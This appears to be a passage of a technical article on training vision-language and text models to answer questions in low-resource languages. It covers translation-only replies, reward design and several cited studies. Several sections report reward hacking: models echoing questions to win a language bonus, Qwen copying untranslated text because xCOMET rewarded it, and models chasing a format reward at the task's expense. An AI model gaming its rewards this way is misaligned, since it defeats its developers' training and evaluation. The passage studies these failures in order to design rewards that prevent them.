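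If a model translates Swahili questions about images instead of answering them, image questions and answers translated into Swahili seem the most promising training data, because they show the model the behaviour it lacks. A few thousand may be enough to start with, provided that someone who knows Swahili checks that the answers respond to the questions. If no usable translation system exists, Swahili questions and answers without images are the next best choice. A developer who can rerun the image training can mix them in. A developer who has only the finished model and its original text model can use Vision-Free Adaptation.

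Merging with the original text model takes little compute, so it makes sense to try it first, as long as the text model answers Swahili questions properly.

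## Training on translation and rewarding answers

Many low-resource languages have some sentences with English translations but no questions and answers about images. Training a model on those translations could help it understand questions in the language, but it could also teach the model to translate questions instead of answering them.

In a constructed training example, the model receives the photograph of the market stall and the prompt "Translate this from Swahili to English: Kuna vikapu vingapi kwenye picha?" The correct output is "How many baskets are there in the picture?"

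The model can already answer that question in English. If the exercise makes its internal state for the Swahili question more like its state for the English one, the rest of the model can answer as usual.

However, the correct output is identical to a translation-only reply, and only the instruction at the start distinguishes the exercise from a real question. If all the Swahili in the training data comes from such exercises, the model can do well in training by translating any Swahili input, regardless of the instruction. The captioning models that Spravil and colleagues trained show how closely a model can tie a language to one task.

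Both effects could occur in the same model, which would then understand more questions but answer a smaller share of them. Accuracy would show only the net result.

### Translation exercises for vision-language models

Fan and colleagues' training method, PLAST, trains only the early layers of the model's backbone on translation. They reason that the early layers interpret the language and later ones solve the task, so this should improve understanding without disturbing how the model works out answers. To choose the layers, they gave the model the same image questions in different languages and compared how many neurons were active at each layer. The number varied most in the first five layers, which hold 15.6 per cent of the backbone's parameters in the 7B models and 12.5 per cent in the 13B ones.

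The researchers trained finished vision-language models on 60,000 exercises, made by translating 12,000 English questions about images into five languages. The exercises contained no answers. For comparison, they trained every layer of a second version on the same exercises and then on English questions with answers, a method called QAlign. They trained every layer of a third version on 138,000 multilingual image examples with answers. The table shows average percentage accuracy on MMBench in six languages, including English.

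| Model | Original | Multilingual answers, all layers | QAlign | PLAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.6 | 54.0 | 36.0 | 56.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.4 | 59.7 | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 47.9 | 51.7 | 32.6 | 53.8 |

PLAST raised the 7B LLaVA model's accuracy in Arabic from 34.6 to 44.4 per cent and barely changed its accuracy in English. QAlign lowered the same model's English accuracy from 64.7 to 44.6 per cent. English questions need no translation, so a tendency to translate is unlikely to explain that loss. QAlign trains all the layers, which seems to have damaged the model more broadly.

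Fan and colleagues did not count how often the trained models translated a question instead of answering it. MMBench is multiple-choice, so it would be of little use for measuring this. They also tested the 7B LLaVA model on MaXM, which requires short written answers, after PLAST training in four of the benchmark's languages. Average accuracy rose from 12.3 to 19.6 per cent. The model was clearly not translating every question, but some of its many wrong answers could still have been translations.

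The study shows a vision-language model translating a question about an image without answering it, although the cause was a prompt, not training. The prompt asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, in a single message, to translate each question into English and then choose an option. Fan and colleagues report that the model often returned only the translation. In one example, it translated an Arabic question about an object and its four options into English but didn't choose an option.

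The prompt asked for a translation, so these replies are not translation-only in the strict sense, and the study does not report how often they occurred. But the missing answers probably help explain why this prompt sharply lowered the model's accuracy in Arabic, while requesting the translation and the answer separately did not.

In *M-MiniGPT4*, Han, Mohamed and Elhoseiny (2026) added parallel text at the end of training. They first aligned images with English captions, then trained the model on image data they had machine-translated into ten languages. The third stage combined more of this data with translated text and a smaller set of parallel texts, including 110,000 translation pairs.

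Han and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the parallel text improved the model's multilingual ability. On a translated version of MMMU, a difficult multiple-choice test, the model scored 33.57 per cent before the third stage and 33.45 per cent after it. In the only pair of training runs that differed solely in the parallel text, the model scored 32.60 per cent with it and 32.93 per cent without it. These differences are too small to show benefit or harm. The researchers report no check for unwanted translation.

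In *From Machine Translation to Image Captioning*, Lara and Raval (2026) trained Aya Vision 32B on translation data for Indigenous languages of the Americas, and then on their target task, image captioning in those languages. They describe the translation stage as an important first step. The finished model wrote captions directly in the requested language and could also translate.

They built the system for a 2026 captioning competition in Bribri, Guaraní, Yucatec Maya, Central Veracruz Nahuatl and Wixárika. The team came first in Yucatec Maya with a different entry, GPT-5.5 without extra training. Bui, Guzmán and colleagues (2026) report in *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* that even the strongest of the 27 systems wrote captions that were understandable but short on detail and cultural knowledge. The competition used chrF++ and human ratings, neither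 of which would distinguish a translation of the request from any other bad caption.

Ending with captions should reduce the risk that the model treats the language as a cue to translate, because the last task it learns in that language isn't translation. A developer can check this by sending the model the same Swahili questions, with no instruction, before and after each stage. If the translation-only rate rises after the translation stage and falls again after the answer stage, the order is working. If the rate stays high, the model needs more training on Swahili questions with answers.

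### One format, trained in different ways

How a model learns from translations can matter more than the translations themselves. In *TAPO*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained two small text-only models to solve school mathematics problems in several languages. In the main format, the model translated the problem into English, reasoned in English, and then gave a final answer.

The researchers taught the model this format in three ways. In ordinary supervised training, the model learned to reproduce a correct translation followed by a ready-made English solution. In a second version, it learned only from its own replies that reached the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight replies to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the better replies more likely. They also tried reinforcement learning without the translation step.

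The table gives the percentage of MGSM problems solved. Each model's average covers the five languages in its training data. The two models were trained on different sets of languages, and neither set included English.

| Training | Qwen, trained languages | Qwen, English | Llama, trained languages | Llama, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 85.5 | 44.4 | 73.6 |
| Supervised, ready-made solutions | 5.0 | 85.6 | 47.1 | 55.4 |
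| Supervised, own correct replies | 50.5 | 80.4 | 67.1 | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.8 | 90.5 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no translation | 65.2 | 89.4 | 71.2 | 86.7 |

The averages for the trained languages are consistent with the individual language scores. The published average for the original Qwen model across all 11 languages appears to be a misprint, because it repeats the figure of 44.8. The individual scores average about 63.0, and this average fell to 24.1 after supervised training on ready-made solutions.

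Huang and colleagues blame the collapse on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. Training a model to copy solutions from another source can require large changes to it. Reinforcement learning starts from replies the model already produces, so it can improve them with smaller changes. The second supervised version, which also used the model's own replies, partly supports this account. Both models became more accurate in the trained languages, although Qwen's English score fell by about 5 points.

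But forgetting does not fully explain Qwen's collapse. After training on ready-made solutions, the model solved as many English problems as before, so it had not forgotten the mathematics. It had become much worse at solving problems in other languages, even languages outside the training data. In German, its accuracy fell from 77.7 to 26.0 per cent. Llama, by contrast, got worse in English but slightly better on average in the trained languages.

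Qwen may have translated the problems badly, reasoned badly after translating them, or stopped after the translation. The accuracy scores don't show which of these happened. Counting the replies that reached a final answer would show whether training had produced something like translation-only replies.

The last two rows of the table also show that reinforcement learning worked almost as well without translation, so most of the improvement came from rewarding correct answers. Huang and colleagues then added a reward for translation quality, which raised Qwen's average from 65.8 to 67.3 per cent. Most of that gain came from Swahili, where accuracy rose from 40.9 to 49.0 per cent.

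A model can also learn to give correct answers without understanding the question. In an early trial, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on Swahili problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Accuracy rose from 13 to 39 per cent, but some of the reasoning made no sense. In one problem, a robe needs two bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white, and the task is to find the total. The model wrote about bird cages but still reached the right answer, three, because it had picked out the numbers correctly.

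### Rewarding an answer as well as a language

A reward for language alone can turn a translation-only reply into an echo. Suppose a developer wants a vision-language model to answer in Swahili and tries three ways of rewarding its replies to the question about the baskets:

- **Language only:** 1 point for replying in Swahili.
- **Added together:** 1 point for a correct answer, plus 0.5 for replying in Swahili.
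- **Answer required:** 1 point for a correct answer, and the extra 0.5 for Swahili only if the answer is correct.

The photograph shows three baskets.

| Reply | Language only | Added together | Answer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kuna vikapu vitatu." (There are three baskets.) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| "There are three baskets." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Kuna vikapu vitano." (There are five baskets.) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
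| "Picha ina vikapu vingapi?" (an echo) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "How many baskets are there in the picture?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first reward, an echo earns as much as a correct answer. The second looks safer because a correct answer earns three times as much as an echo, but it can fail in the same way. Huang and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, which compares each reply with others to the same question:

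advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the model writes four replies, of which three are English translations of the question and one is an echo. With the second reward, they earn 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so the echo's advantage is

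(0.5 − 0.125) ÷ 0.217 ≈ 1.7

The language-only reward would give the echo the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. Even a small language bonus can therefore teach the model to echo when no reply in the group is correct. The third reward is zero for all four replies, so the model learns nothing from that group.

In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) used a reward like the third one to train nine models on text-only reasoning problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and only correct answers could earn another 0.5 for following the required format and 0.5 for reasoning in the chosen language. They report that this design avoided problems seen in early trials with low-resource languages, where training collapsed or models learned to earn the format reward at the expense of the task.

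Dobler and colleagues' language bonus still worked, with models reasoning in the language of the prompt in 94.9 per cent of their replies in the languages used for training. Rewarding English reasoning instead gave accuracy scores 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model. The bonus applied to the language of the reasoning, so these figures do not show how well it would control the language of a short answer.

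Requiring an answer has a drawback. The model has to produce some correct answers before the reward can make them more common. Dobler and colleagues faced a similar limit with language, and rewarded reasoning in a given language only if at least 2.5 per cent of the model's original replies already used it. If a model answered a Swahili question correctly 2.5 per cent of the time, a group of eight replies would contain at least one correct answer only about 18 per cent of the time:

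1 − 0.975⁸ ≈ 0.18

A model that almost always translates would therefore learn slowly. The developer could first train it on a small number of Swahili questions with answers, or begin training with prompts that explicitly ask for an answer and remove that instruction later.

#### When a translation reward produced copies

In one version of their method, Huang and colleagues rewarded the model's translations using xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. xCOMET often gave high scores to text that the model had copied without translating, and Qwen learned to copy in several languages. A separate judge model rated its German translations at 84 out of 100 before training and 51 afterwards. The Swahili rating fell from 8 to 0.

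After training, the model still solved 83.6 per cent of the German problems, up from 77.7 per cent, and 45.3 per cent of the Swahili ones, up from 13.2 per cent. Because it was also rewarded for correct answers, it copied the problem and then solved it. Without that second reward, nothing would have discouraged it from stopping after copying the problem.

When the researchers added the two rewards into a single score for the whole reply, the score pushed training in the wrong direction for about 30 per cent of replies. A reply with a wrong answer could score above average because its translation was good, and one with a correct answer could score below average because its translation was poor. Scoring the translation and the solution separately avoided this and gave slightly better results.

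#### Rewarding similar meaning

Checking a number is easy, but many questions about images have answers that people can phrase in different ways. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used a more flexible reward to train a text-only model in Tibetan. They converted each reply and a reference text into vectors and measured how similar the two were. A second check looked at whether the reply kept to the right script:

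reward = 1.5 × similarity + 1.0 × language check

The reward formula treats similarity below a threshold as zero. Zhang and colleagues call the language check a hard constraint, but the formula adds its score to the similarity score. A reply in Tibetan with the wrong meaning can therefore earn 1.0 out of 2.5.

This did not seem to cause trouble on their two tasks, translation and headline writing, but it would be riskier for answering questions. A reply that echoes the question would pass the language check and could also earn points for similarity, because a question about baskets shares much of its meaning with a sentence that answers it. Multiplying the two parts of the reward would not solve this. The reward needs a separate check that the reply answers the question, such as the yes-or-no questions for a judge model described earlier.

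The language check was still necessary. In a version of the reward that also measured word overlap, removing the check cut similarity to the reference from 0.62 to 0.23. Without the check, the model often mixed Tibetan with Chinese.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their reinforcement learning method with supervised training on the same data. Supervised training produced better translations, with a similarity score of 0.83 against 0.72. But it damaged the model's Chinese more, lowering its average score on a reading test to 41.8, compared with 47.0 after reinforcement learning. For headlines, a judge model rated reinforcement learning better in 51 per cent of comparisons and supervised training better in 35 per cent.

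One of their experiments addresses whether learning to translate helps with other tasks. They took models trained on translation and trained them further on 1,000 headlines. The table shows how close the models' headlines were to the references, where 1 is the highest score.

| Training before the headlines | Similarity to reference |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Supervised translation | 0.55 |
| Translation with reinforcement learning | 0.57 |

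Learning to translate gave the model a better start on a different task, as Lara and Raval found with captions. In both cases, the model was then trained on its intended task, so neither result shows that translation training is safe without that step.

All of these reward experiments used text-only tasks. For a vision-language model, questions about numbers, colours and signs would be the easiest to start with, because a program can check the answers. The number of baskets would need to vary between photographs, or the model could earn the reward by always answering "vitatu" (three).

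### Whether a correction carries over to other languages

A developer may have training data for only one or two low-resource languages. The best evidence that a correction in one language can carry over to others comes from text-only translation, where models sometimes answer questions they should translate. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) asked models of different sizes to translate English sentences, with and without an instruction describing the audience and tone.

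The instructions generally helped larger models but made the smallest one, Gemma 3 4B, less reliable. With them, it made critical errors in 45.5 per cent of its Javanese translations and 16.5 per cent of its Ukrainian ones, compared with about 7 and 3 per cent without them. Most of these errors were replies in the wrong language, such as Indonesian instead of Javanese, or failures to do the task, such as answering a question instead of translating it. Larger models in the same family made such errors less than 0.6 per cent of the time.

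Merx and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make the 4B model imitate the 27B version's translations. An adapter trained only on Ukrainian reduced critical errors in Javanese from 45.5 to 7.6 per cent. The model still translated as well as before when it received no instruction about the audience.

The adapter's training data contained no Javanese, so the model cannot have learned the language from it. More likely, the model learned to use the extra instruction while still doing the task. The published rates combine wrong-language replies with answers given in place of translations, so the improvement may have come mostly from a drop in wrong-language replies.

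Teaching a vision-language model to answer questions in Swahili might also reduce translation-only replies in languages for which no training data exists. A developer could test this by leaving a language such as Kinyarwanda out of the training data and comparing how often the model only translates Kinyarwanda questions before and after training.
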